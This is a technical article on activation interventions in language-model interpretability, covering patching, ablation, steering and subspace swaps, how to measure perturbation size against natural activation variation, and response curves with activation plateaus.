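# Perturbation size and realistic model states in activation interventions

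## What activation interventions assume about the model's internal state

In an activation intervention, a researcher changes a neural network's activations while it processes an input, to see how the output changes. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one piece of the input text. These interventions are the main experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the answer changes when a researcher overwrites an activation, this shows that the activation can affect the answer. Whether the experiment also shows how the network answers on ordinary text depends on how far the change moved the activation and whether ordinary text ever puts the network in the resulting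 state.

### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, the word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. The vector that the layers update at each token position is called the residual stream.

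Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, and at each position it can read the residual streams of only that position and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the stream after layer ℓ as the sum of the initial vector h⁽⁰⁾ and every attention and MLP update from layers 1 to ℓ. Every later component takes its input from the stream, so a change at one site (one layer and one token position) can affect everything downstream.

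Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total z through a simple nonlinear function. The textbook choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero when z is negative and z itself otherwise. Many language models use smoother functions of a similar shape. A ReLU neuron may output zero on every ordinary input, but an intervention that pushes the residual stream far enough in the right direction can still activate it.

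After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the state of the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect on the model's outputs. One common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, for example logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it more than the other common measures, partly because components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily shift the difference by a fixed amount. Adding 2 to a logit, however, may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

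The logit difference can be misleading, especially when perturbations are large. Suppose a model strongly prefers Rome to Paris, so that the difference is −5. An intervention that merely scrambles the computation pulls all the answers towards equal scores, so the difference rises towards 0, which looks like progress towards Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately.

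Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output instead of two chosen answers. If P is the next-token distribution of the unmodified run and Q is that of the modified run, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), which equals zero only when the two distributions match. It includes every change in the output, even those that do not interest the researcher, so a large value shows that the intervention changed the output but not how.

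### Four kinds of intervention

Take the sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Rome".

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher first runs the model on a source prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and saves the activations. A run on the target prompt, the same sentence about the Colosseum, gives the baseline. The researcher then runs the target prompt again, replacing the activation at a chosen site with the saved one. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the prompt's language,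 while patching from a version ending in "the country of" would locate the part that selects which fact about the landmark to recall. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For instance, a researcher replaces the output of one MLP with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether the model still places the Colosseum in Rome. This test is less specific than patching because the activations behind the answer carry several pieces of information, such as that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing any of these can damage the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda add that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and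 that ablation tends to take a model further from its usual states than patching does.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, and then lets the run continue. The vector v is often a difference between two averages. To steer the Colosseum sentence, one could average the activations on many sentences about Paris, subtract the average on sentences about Rome, and add the result at some middle layer. The researcher can choose any α, and the method does not ensure that h + αv resembles an activation from real text.

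Swapping a learned subspace is a finer version of patching. Its best-known form is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe as patching in a transformed set of coordinates. An invertible matrix W converts an activation h into new coordinates z = Wh. The hypothesis is that some block of these coordinates holds one variable, here the city. The intervention replaces that block in the Colosseum activation with the same block from the Eiffel Tower activation and converts back:

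ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D) W h_target + D W h_source]

D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the block, and I is the identity matrix. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts W until the swap makes the model give the answer the hypothesis predicts, in this case Paris. The rest of the Colosseum activation should stay unchanged. The score is the share of new cases in which the swap produces the predicted answer. Because training optimizes only for the answer, W may converge to any subspace that produces it.

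### The shared assumption and the trade-off

All four methods yield evidence about mechanism only on the assumption that the model could plausibly be in the altered state. Grant and colleagues call this assumption fundamental and say it often goes untested; they mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) likewise starts from the gap between what an intervention produces and what the model does on natural input. The assumption matters because training fits the later layers to the activations that earlier layers produce from text. The later layers will also compute an answer from any other vector of the right dimension, but their behaviour there need not resemble their behaviour on text.

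Patching can produce an unrealistic state even when every value comes from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove this for a case where the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions. One activation is on the right-hand edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another is on the top edge, at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (r, r). Each coordinate is within its natural range, but the point is r√2 from the centre, about 1.4 times the radius, so it lies outside the disc. They extend the result to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Patching a whole activation avoids this particular problem, because the copied vector did occur in a real run, but the activations at the other token positions come from a different prompt.

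Some researchers check how large their interventions are relative to natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the shifts that steering, patching and added noise caused in Gemma 3's activations with the natural differences between activations at the same positions over 3,000 trials. The interventions moved activations about as far at the token position of interest as at the next one, but their effects on the model's stated confidence differed markedly between the two, which generic disruption would not easily explain. The comparison is weaker evidence against a subtler possibility, that the shift at the effective position triggered a computation that ordinary inputs never use there.

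An intervention must change an activation enough that later layers don't simply ignore the change, but keep it within the range the model naturally produces. Many natural activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region in which changes barely affect the output, so a null result is uninformative if the change stays within the plateau. If the change takes the activation outside the natural range, a positive result may be poor evidence of how the model ordinarily operates. No perturbation size is guaranteed to meet both requirements. Natural activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a step of a given length can be routine in one direction and unprecedented in another. Later layers also respond more strongly to steps in some directions than in others.

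The perturbation sizes that work may not even overlap with the sizes that occur naturally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, which broke the task. They tried to restore it by adding a steering vector once, at the final token of the prompt. They built the vector from the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts. For comparison, they replaced the final-token activation at every remaining layer with the one from the correct prompt, which made the models choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

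The natural difference between the correct and shuffled activations had a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. When Shih and colleagues scaled the steering vector to the length of that difference, it produced 0.7% of the yardstick effect in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama. At full strength it produced 54% and 82%, but it was 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at the one layer also had almost no effect. The task may therefore depend on activations at several layers or positions, which a natural-sized change at that site could not restore. Shih and colleagues picked one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so these results don't show how common such a gap is.

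Even at full strength, size alone did not determine the effect in these tests. A random direction of the same length had 18% of the yardstick effect in Qwen and moved the answer the wrong way in Llama. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts steered outputs into too weak, successful and too strong, and finds that the range of successful strengths shifts and changes width from one concept to the next. One method also needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct than on the other two models, so a strength that works in one experiment can't be assumed to work in another.

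### What a successful intervention can support

How much an unrealistic state matters depends on what the researcher concludes from the intervention. Suppose adding a direction to an activation changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The researcher might conclude that the model carries information about the landmark's city at that site, that adding the direction is enough to control the answer, or that the model uses this activation to determine the city when it reads ordinary text.

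The most modest claim is that the model carries the information. Researchers often support it without any intervention, by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off natural activations. Patching can also support it, even if the patched state is unrealistic. The patched run differs from the baseline only in a single copied activation, so if the answer follows the source landmark over many pairs of prompts, the information about the landmark can only have come from that activation. The later layers only have to read out this information, which they can do correctly even when the model's overall state is unrealistic. The copied activation must still be natural. The argument is less secure with DAS, because the learned map may itself produce some of the apparent alignment. Liu and Chen cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible map can align any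 network with any algorithm.

A model can also contain information that it does not use. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that a probe finds information without showing how the model uses it, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable direction may have no causal link to the output. Failed steering also does not prove that the information is absent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes five families of factual concepts that, at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, score above 0.7 on a nonlinear measure and zero on a linear one. These concepts are present at that layer, but the difference of averages does not point in a direction that shifts the output.

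The claim that a direction suffices for control does not require a realistic state, because it concerns the altered model. If adding αv reliably makes the model answer "Paris", then αv controls the answer under the conditions tested, however strange the resulting activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An intervention that makes a model refuse shows that changes at that layer alter refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. Someone who only wants a working control may accept that limit, but a direction found on one distribution or task may fail on another (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

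The claim that the model naturally uses the mechanism is about how the later layers process activations produced by text without intervention, whereas the experiment shows how they process ĥ. The experiment supports the claim only if ĥ resembles natural activations in every respect that affects the later layers. Otherwise, the right answer may come from a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Liu and Chen therefore call an intervention pernicious for this kind of claim when its result depends on downstream computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

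That condition requires less than complete realism. Suppose that the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and that v is a direction with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result, however long v is. Grant and colleagues class such a change as harmless to claims about the multiplication's output. It can still mislead someone making a claim about the individual weights, because their separate products with the activation change even though the changes cancel in the total.

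A realistic state is also not enough to establish which mechanism the model normally uses. Patching shows that a component can change the output, but another route through the network might produce the same change. Joshi and colleagues list inferring necessity from sufficiency as a common error. Shih and colleagues require more than a changed answer to conclude that an edit altered the state the model computes from. Later operations must also use the edited value as the hypothesis predicts, so that changing the next operation changes the result accordingly.

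Published work often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged a claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than mistaken findings.

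## Measuring the size of a perturbation against natural variation

An intervention turns an activation h into an altered activation ĥ. The simplest measure of the change is the length of ĥ − h, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. How large a given length is depends on the layer, since a change of length 100 is enormous where activations have length 80 and minor where they have length 5,000. The direction of the change also matters, because activations within a layer vary more in some directions than in others. Researchers therefore compare the change with some natural quantity, and their choice of quantity can determine whether an intervention looks small or extreme.

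### Raw coefficients

Steering papers often report only the coefficient α in h + αv. The length of the change is |α|·‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the norm (length) of v, so |α| equals this length only if v has norm 1.

Coefficients don't transfer between models even when every vector has length 1. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models away from sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. They tried coefficients up to 5,000 in either direction on Gemma 2 27B, but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are shorter at the chosen layer. Some Qwen runs collapsed into repetitive loops at 500, which was the weakest setting they tried on Gemma.

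The gap is wider still in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which reports coefficients of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. These coefficients scale feature directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The paper attributes most of the gap to one SAE's directions all having length 1 while the other's don't. But the paper's formula divides each direction by its length before applying the coefficient, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector. If the experiments followed that formula, the Gemma vectors really were far longer, and a difference in activation scale is the likelier explanation.

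The same problem occurs inside a single model. In Gemma 2 2B, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. Large coefficients did the most damage in early layers, where the activations have smaller norms.

Using raw coefficients can create an apparent finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With unscaled vectors, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, the effect appeared to grow steadily with model size. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient gave each model a different dose. Wu and colleagues then set the dose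 as a share of the activation norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. The slope was now 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which is compatible with no trend and also with a moderate rise. The trend also depended on the outcome measure, as it was not significant under a stricter measure even in raw units.

### Length as a fraction of the activation norm

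The usual remedy is to replace αv with c‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and c is the added vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length. At c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation in any model or layer.

Papers differ in which activation norm they use. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the norm of each token's own activation, whereas Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, use the average norm over a validation set. Suppose the average is 100 and two tokens have activations of length 50 and 200. With c = 0.5, the first method adds vectors of length 25 and 100. The second adds a vector of length 50 to both, which is as long as the shorter activation and a quarter as long as the longer one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports both the raw coefficient and the resulting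 fraction of the layer's typical norm, so readers can reproduce the run and compare it with others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, likewise plot their steering of GPT-4o against the typical norm at the layer.

A fraction of the norm doesn't show how far activations normally move. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers, activations at layers 22 to 24 have an average length of about 244 to 391, but the average activations for emotional and neutral inputs are only 33 to 59 apart. A vector as long as the activation (c = 1) would be roughly seven times as long as these natural contrasts. This comparison slightly understates natural variation, because averaging cancels the differences between individual inputs, so two single activations usually lie further apart than two averages. But activations can be long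 mainly because of a component they all share, in which case their length is a poor guide to how much they vary.

Perturbations that are the same fraction of the activation norm can also have different effects in different models. As a control, Kelkar and colleagues added random vectors at a strength of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen, to allow for the difference in norms. These changed the sycophancy score by an average of −0.15 on Gemma and −0.76 on Qwen, where the effects of individual vectors varied widely. The factor of ten only roughly matches the ratio of the two models' norms, but Qwen seems more sensitive to perturbations in any direction.

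*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a similar case in a model with 2 billion parameters. The activation norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and the same coefficients that worked at layer 22 made the output incoherent at layer 24. The paper attributes this to a force about 2.5 times greater. But it also says that the norm scales a coefficient's force, which suggests that the added vectors grew in proportion to the activations. If so, their size relative to the activations was the same at both layers, and layer 24 was more sensitive to a perturbation of that relative size.

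### Angle and norm

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. The angle θ between h and ĥ measures the first change:

cos θ = (h · ĥ) / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖)

Adding a vector that is orthogonal to the activation and equally long turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long. The two vectors form the sides of a square, and ĥ is its diagonal. Rotating the activation by θ without changing its norm moves it a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2) times the norm, which is 0.68 times the norm for 40 degrees.

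| Change to an activation of length 1 | Distance moved | Angle turned | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an orthogonal vector of length 1 | 1.00 | 45° | 1.41 |
| Double the activation | 1.00 | 0° | 2.00 |
| Rotate by 40° at constant norm | 0.68 | 40° | 1.00 |
| Add an orthogonal vector of length 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 1.005 |

The first two changes have the same vector length but differ in almost every other way. The last is nearly a pure rotation, so preserving the norm makes little difference for small orthogonal steps.

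The change in norm matters for large steps, because natural norms vary little at many sites. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of 5,918 question–answer pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 3 onwards, their standard deviation was between 1.7% and 8% of the mean. Multiplying an average norm by 1.41 therefore puts it at least five standard deviations above the mean. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that this relative spread shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of coordinates, as the theory of high-dimensional vectors predicts. When the spread is small, natural activations in a layer lie close to the surface of a sphere and differ mostly in direction. Gemma fits this description less well, since *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering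 through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found much larger variation in its norms than in those of Llama or Qwen across most layers.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the norm matters to what the model does. They trained simple classifiers to recognize concepts such as sentiment and toxicity. These did about as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, and close to chance when they had only the norm. So the norm carries little information about these concepts. It did affect the quality of the steered text. The experiment rotated each activation x, with norm r, until its cosine with the concept direction s reached a target γ, and separately scaled the length by β:

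y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here v is the unit vector along the part of x orthogonal to s. At γ = 0.7, a strong rotation, β = 1.2 gave better predictions of ordinary text than β = 1 in every test split, with little change in the steering effect. Reporting only the angle would hide this difference. The result is also evidence against treating a natural norm as proof that the model is working normally, since the model predicted text better here with activations that were longer than natural.

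Angles, like lengths, need to be compared with natural variation. In the model from *FearCaut-Qwen*, a 40-degree rotation would move an activation almost five times as far as the average emotional contrast, without changing the activation's norm.

### Natural standard deviations

Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A step of length 10 is one standard deviation along the first axis, which is common, but ten along the second, which ordinary text would almost never produce. Both steps have the same length and are the same fraction of the activation's norm, and they often turn the activation by the same angle.

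To measure a step in a single direction, a researcher divides its length by the standard deviation of natural activations in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to all directions at once, and measures how far an activation x lies from the natural mean μ:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. When the axes are uncorrelated, as in the example, the formula reduces to √[(x₁/10)² + (x₂/1)²], where x₁ and x₂ are measured from the mean. The point (10, 0) has distance 1 and (0, 10) has distance 10. The point (20, 0) has distance only 2, even though it is twice as far from the mean as (0, 10) in ordinary length.

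The Mahalanobis distance needs calibrating because it grows with the number of dimensions. The average squared distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so a distance of 14 is typical in 200 dimensions and extreme in two. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets its limit at the 95th percentile of the distances of natural activations, so one natural activation in twenty counts as off-distribution.

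Estimating Σ is also difficult. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has over 8 million distinct entries, and a researcher can't invert the estimate without more samples than coordinates. Both *In-Distribution Steering* and Liu and Chen therefore first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the sample varies most. Liu and Chen keep 200 of these directions and add a penalty for any part of the activation that lies outside them. Without the penalty, a step along a discarded direction would have a measured size of zero, even though natural activations hardly vary in that direction and the step may be larger than any variation seen in them.

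The Mahalanobis distance also treats the natural distribution as a single ellipsoidal cloud. If activations form two separate clusters, say for singular and plural subjects, the point midway between them is at the overall mean, so its distance is zero even if no natural activation comes near it.

Experiments on SAE features often use another natural unit, a multiple of the feature's usual value. This makes interventions easy to describe, but the same multiple can move the activation by very different amounts. If two features have directions of length 1 and usual values of 2 and 20, setting each to 15 times its usual value moves the activation by 28 and 280 respectively. Three times the usual value may also be common for one feature and never seen for another. Even the usual value can be unnatural if the feature never appears in that context, or never alongside the other active features.

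### Why natural coordinates can form an unnatural activation

This last problem can also arise without SAE features. In the disc example of Grant and colleagues, patching one coordinate between two natural activations could produce a point at r√2 from the centre of a disc of radius r. Their general condition is that a patch combining the first coordinate of activation u with the second coordinate of activation v, both measured from the centre, gives a point (u₁, v₂) outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². The point at r√2 is the worst case, where both values are at their maximum. If activations fill the disc evenly and a researcher patches random pairs, a fraction 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%, of the patched points fall outside, and checking each coordinate against its own natural range would catch none of them.

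Grant and colleagues then prove which sets patching can never leave. Suppose that patching any coordinates between any two activations in a set always gives another member of the set. Choose any values t₁, …, t_d such that each tᵢ is the i-th coordinate of some member. Start from a member whose first coordinate is t₁, patch in t₂ from a member that has it as its second coordinate, then t₃, and so on. Each patch gives another member, so (t₁, …, t_d) is in the set. The set therefore contains every combination of its coordinate values. If it is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, it must be a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

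Real activations have correlated coordinates, so they are unlikely to fill such a box. The theorem implies that some patches must leave any other convex region. It doesn't determine how many will leave or how far they will go, so researchers have to measure both on the activations themselves.

### Distances from a sample of natural activations

Several measures compare an altered activation with a stored sample of natural ones and don't assume that natural activations form a single ellipsoidal cloud. The simplest is the distance to the nearest neighbour in the sample. It would flag the point in the empty region between two clusters that the Mahalanobis distance misses. But it depends on how densely the sample covers the space. With thousands of coordinates, even a natural activation outside the sample may be far from all the stored ones, so the altered activation's distance needs to be compared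 with the distances for such natural activations.

The local-PCA residual allows for movement along the natural region. Around a stored activation, the method fits a flat surface to the nearest neighbours and measures how far the altered activation sticks out from it. Grant and colleagues define it as

D(x) = minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(x − xᵢ)‖

where xᵢ is a stored activation, I is the identity matrix and Pᵢ projects onto the local surface, which keeps enough directions to explain 95% of the variance among the neighbours. Movement within the surface costs nothing, so an activation could travel far past the last natural example and still score zero. The surface is also small compared with the space around it. Liu and Chen use 30 neighbours, and 30 points can define at most 29 directions of variation.

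Other measures compare a whole set of altered activations with a whole set of natural ones. Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) treats the sets as two piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. For two sets of equal size, this amounts to pairing each altered activation with a natural one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Fréchet distance instead summarizes each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

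‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so two sets with the same mean but standard deviations of 10 and 1 have a distance of 81. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, even if one forms a single cloud and the other forms two clusters.

Neither distance measures whether an activation suits its prompt. If a researcher shuffled natural activations among prompts, every activation would be wrong for its context, but both distances would be zero because the set of activations would be unchanged.

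Both also depend on sampling. Luo and colleagues computed Fréchet distances with 50,000 real activations, taking one token per document from a large collection of web text. Two natural samples from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were 0.22 apart, while SAE reconstructions of real activations had a distance of 1.99. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, these distances were 2.60 and 6.91. The larger model's reconstruction distance is over three times the smaller model's, but its natural samples also differ far more from each other. The reconstruction distance is 2.7 times the distance between natural samples in the larger model and 9 times in the smaller one.

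The reference sample should come from the same layer as the perturbed activation and from a comparable token position. *In-Distribution Steering* notes that activations at answer tokens may follow a different distribution from those at prompt tokens. A narrow sample can also make ordinary activations look unusual. For example, Liu and Chen's pronoun task uses prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", built from 20 pairs of nouns, 20 places and 12 verbs. An activation from a newspaper article could be far from all the activations these prompts produce and still be natural for the model.

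A narrow sample can also make an intervention look more natural than it is. If a patch copies an activation from a prompt in the reference sample, its nearest-neighbour distance is zero by construction. Liu and Chen acknowledge that they estimated natural ranges on the same templated prompts they intervened on, and that held-out natural data would be a stricter standard. But with a very broad sample, an activation that is normal in French poetry would pass as natural in an English sentence about Rome.

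### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues compared activations altered by three common methods with natural activations. The first method was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They repeated an earlier experiment on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer. The reference activations came from prompts in which the entities or attributes actually occupied the swapped positions. The second method replaced activations at layer 25 of the same model with their SAE reconstructions, over 2,000 vectors. The third was Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how large the swapped subspace should be. For this method, they compared 1,000 altered activations with natural ones that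 had the values the swap was supposed to produce.

In all three cases, the EMD between altered and natural activations exceeded the baseline distance between sets of natural activations. In plots of the first two principal components, the altered activations also spread away from the natural ones, even for methods that reliably produced the expected answers. The SAE result agrees with the Fréchet distances Luo and colleagues found using other SAEs and a much larger sample.

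The survey shows that ordinary methods can push activations outside their natural distribution, but its results can't be used to rank the methods. EMD is in the same units as vector length, so it tends to be larger where activations are longer, and the three tests used different sites and reference sets. The figure for mean-difference patching is averaged over all layers, so layers with long activations can dominate it. Grant and colleagues also found that EMD didn't always match how far apart the activations looked in the plots. They add that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method or its conclusions. Liu and Chen later found that distances at the intervention site poorly predict which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism.

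## Varying the size and reading the response curve

No perturbation size suits every site and direction, and a test at one size can't show how the response changes with size, so researchers often test a range. They fix a site and a direction, increase the size in steps, and run the rest of the model at each step. They plot the change in a downstream measure from the unmodified run against the perturbation size. If this response curve rises in a straight line, the later layers pass the change on in proportion to its size. If the curve stays low and then climbs steeply, the later layers largely cancel small changes and respond only to larger ones.

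### Setting up a sweep

The researcher can move the activation h in a straight line to h + αd, or rotate it towards d at constant norm to separate the effect of direction from that of length. The researcher can also interpolate between two activations A and B that the model produces from text, using A + α(B − A) with α running from 0 to 1. Only the points between A and B are then artificial.

The downstream measure also affects the curve's shape. KL divergence is zero in the unmodified run and can't be negative, so its curve starts with zero slope even if the logits change at a constant rate. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and an intervention moves their logit difference steadily from 5 to −5. The KL divergence is about 1% of its final value a quarter of the way along and 13% halfway. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE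 Latents in GPT-2*, saw step-like KL curves even when they perturbed activations linearly just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to flatten the response. They therefore preferred the L2 (straight-line) distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations after the last layer. A flat start in a KL curve is evidence about the network only if the curve from another starting point, measured in the same way, lacks it.

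### Plateaus around natural activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, made that comparison on GPT-2 small. They perturbed the residual stream at layer 1 (counting from 0), at the last token of 10-token passages of web text, and measured the effect on the logits and on late-layer activations. The KL divergence barely changed until they had rotated a real activation by about 40 degrees in a random direction. They found no such flat region when they started from an activation drawn from a normal distribution.

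A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 0.68 times its norm. At the same site in the same model, Giglemiani and colleagues report a typical norm of about 56 and a mean distance of about 40 between two natural activations, which is 0.71 times the norm. GPT-2's output therefore hardly changes when an activation moves in a random direction by about the distance between activations from two unrelated passages.

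Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between natural activations instead. They patched the last token's activation after the first layer of Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F(X) is the last-layer activation that the model computes when X replaces the original activation. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The curve was flat near both ends with a sharp jump between them. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts share one. The second inference is weaker, because they divided each curve by its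 final value, which hides how large the total change was. A straight line could come from a small drift within one region, or from a model that has no regions at all.

Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became steeper as training progressed and as models grew, with OLMo-1B levelling off earlier than OLMo-7B. The regions are also coarse compared with the switching of individual MLP gates. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign while an interpolation crossed one boundary.

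Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Plateaus did appear in later rotation experiments on Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the procedure.

### How the layers produce plateaus

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced plateaus to the MLP blocks. The researchers interpolated between prompts that differed only in the last token, and froze the outputs of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at their averages over the interpolation. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus, while freezing attention had little effect on them. Freezing either one puts the model in an unusual state, but general disruption is unlikely to explain the result, because freezing attention changed so little. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization produced almost the same curves as the original. Finlayson, Pernice and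 colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to MLPs, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper as more layers separated the intervention from the measurement. The MLPs were most sensitive to small input changes at the point in the interpolation where the output jumped. This is consistent with each layer slightly shrinking differences within a region and stretching them at its boundary. If each of 30 layers shrank a deviation by 5%, about a fifth of it would remain at the end. A perturbation can therefore seem negligible at the output but still be visible a few layers after the intervention.

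### The baseline direction

To show that a direction is special, a researcher has to compare it with other directions at the same perturbation size. Heimersheim and Mendel started from a real activation x and compared steps towards another real activation with steps towards a random one with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Matching the covariance makes the comparison fairer, because an isotropic direction (one equally likely to point anywhere) puts much of its length along axes where real activations hardly vary. GPT-2's output changed after a smaller step towards the real activation than towards the random one, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of its own features.

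Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from x to a target t is t − x, so a step along it also removes part of x:

x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

At α = 0.3, the perturbation removes 30% of the original activation, whatever the target. Lee and Heimersheim built directions that don't contain x, by subtracting one covariance-matched random activation from another ("cov-random mixture") or one unrelated real activation from another. They tested these at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens. Directions that included −x changed the output more than those that didn't. Among the directions without −x, real and covariance-matched ones had almost the same effect. Heimersheim later noted on the earlier post that he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions. The −x component is less of a problem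 for the evidence for plateaus, because that evidence comes from comparing starting points rather than directions.

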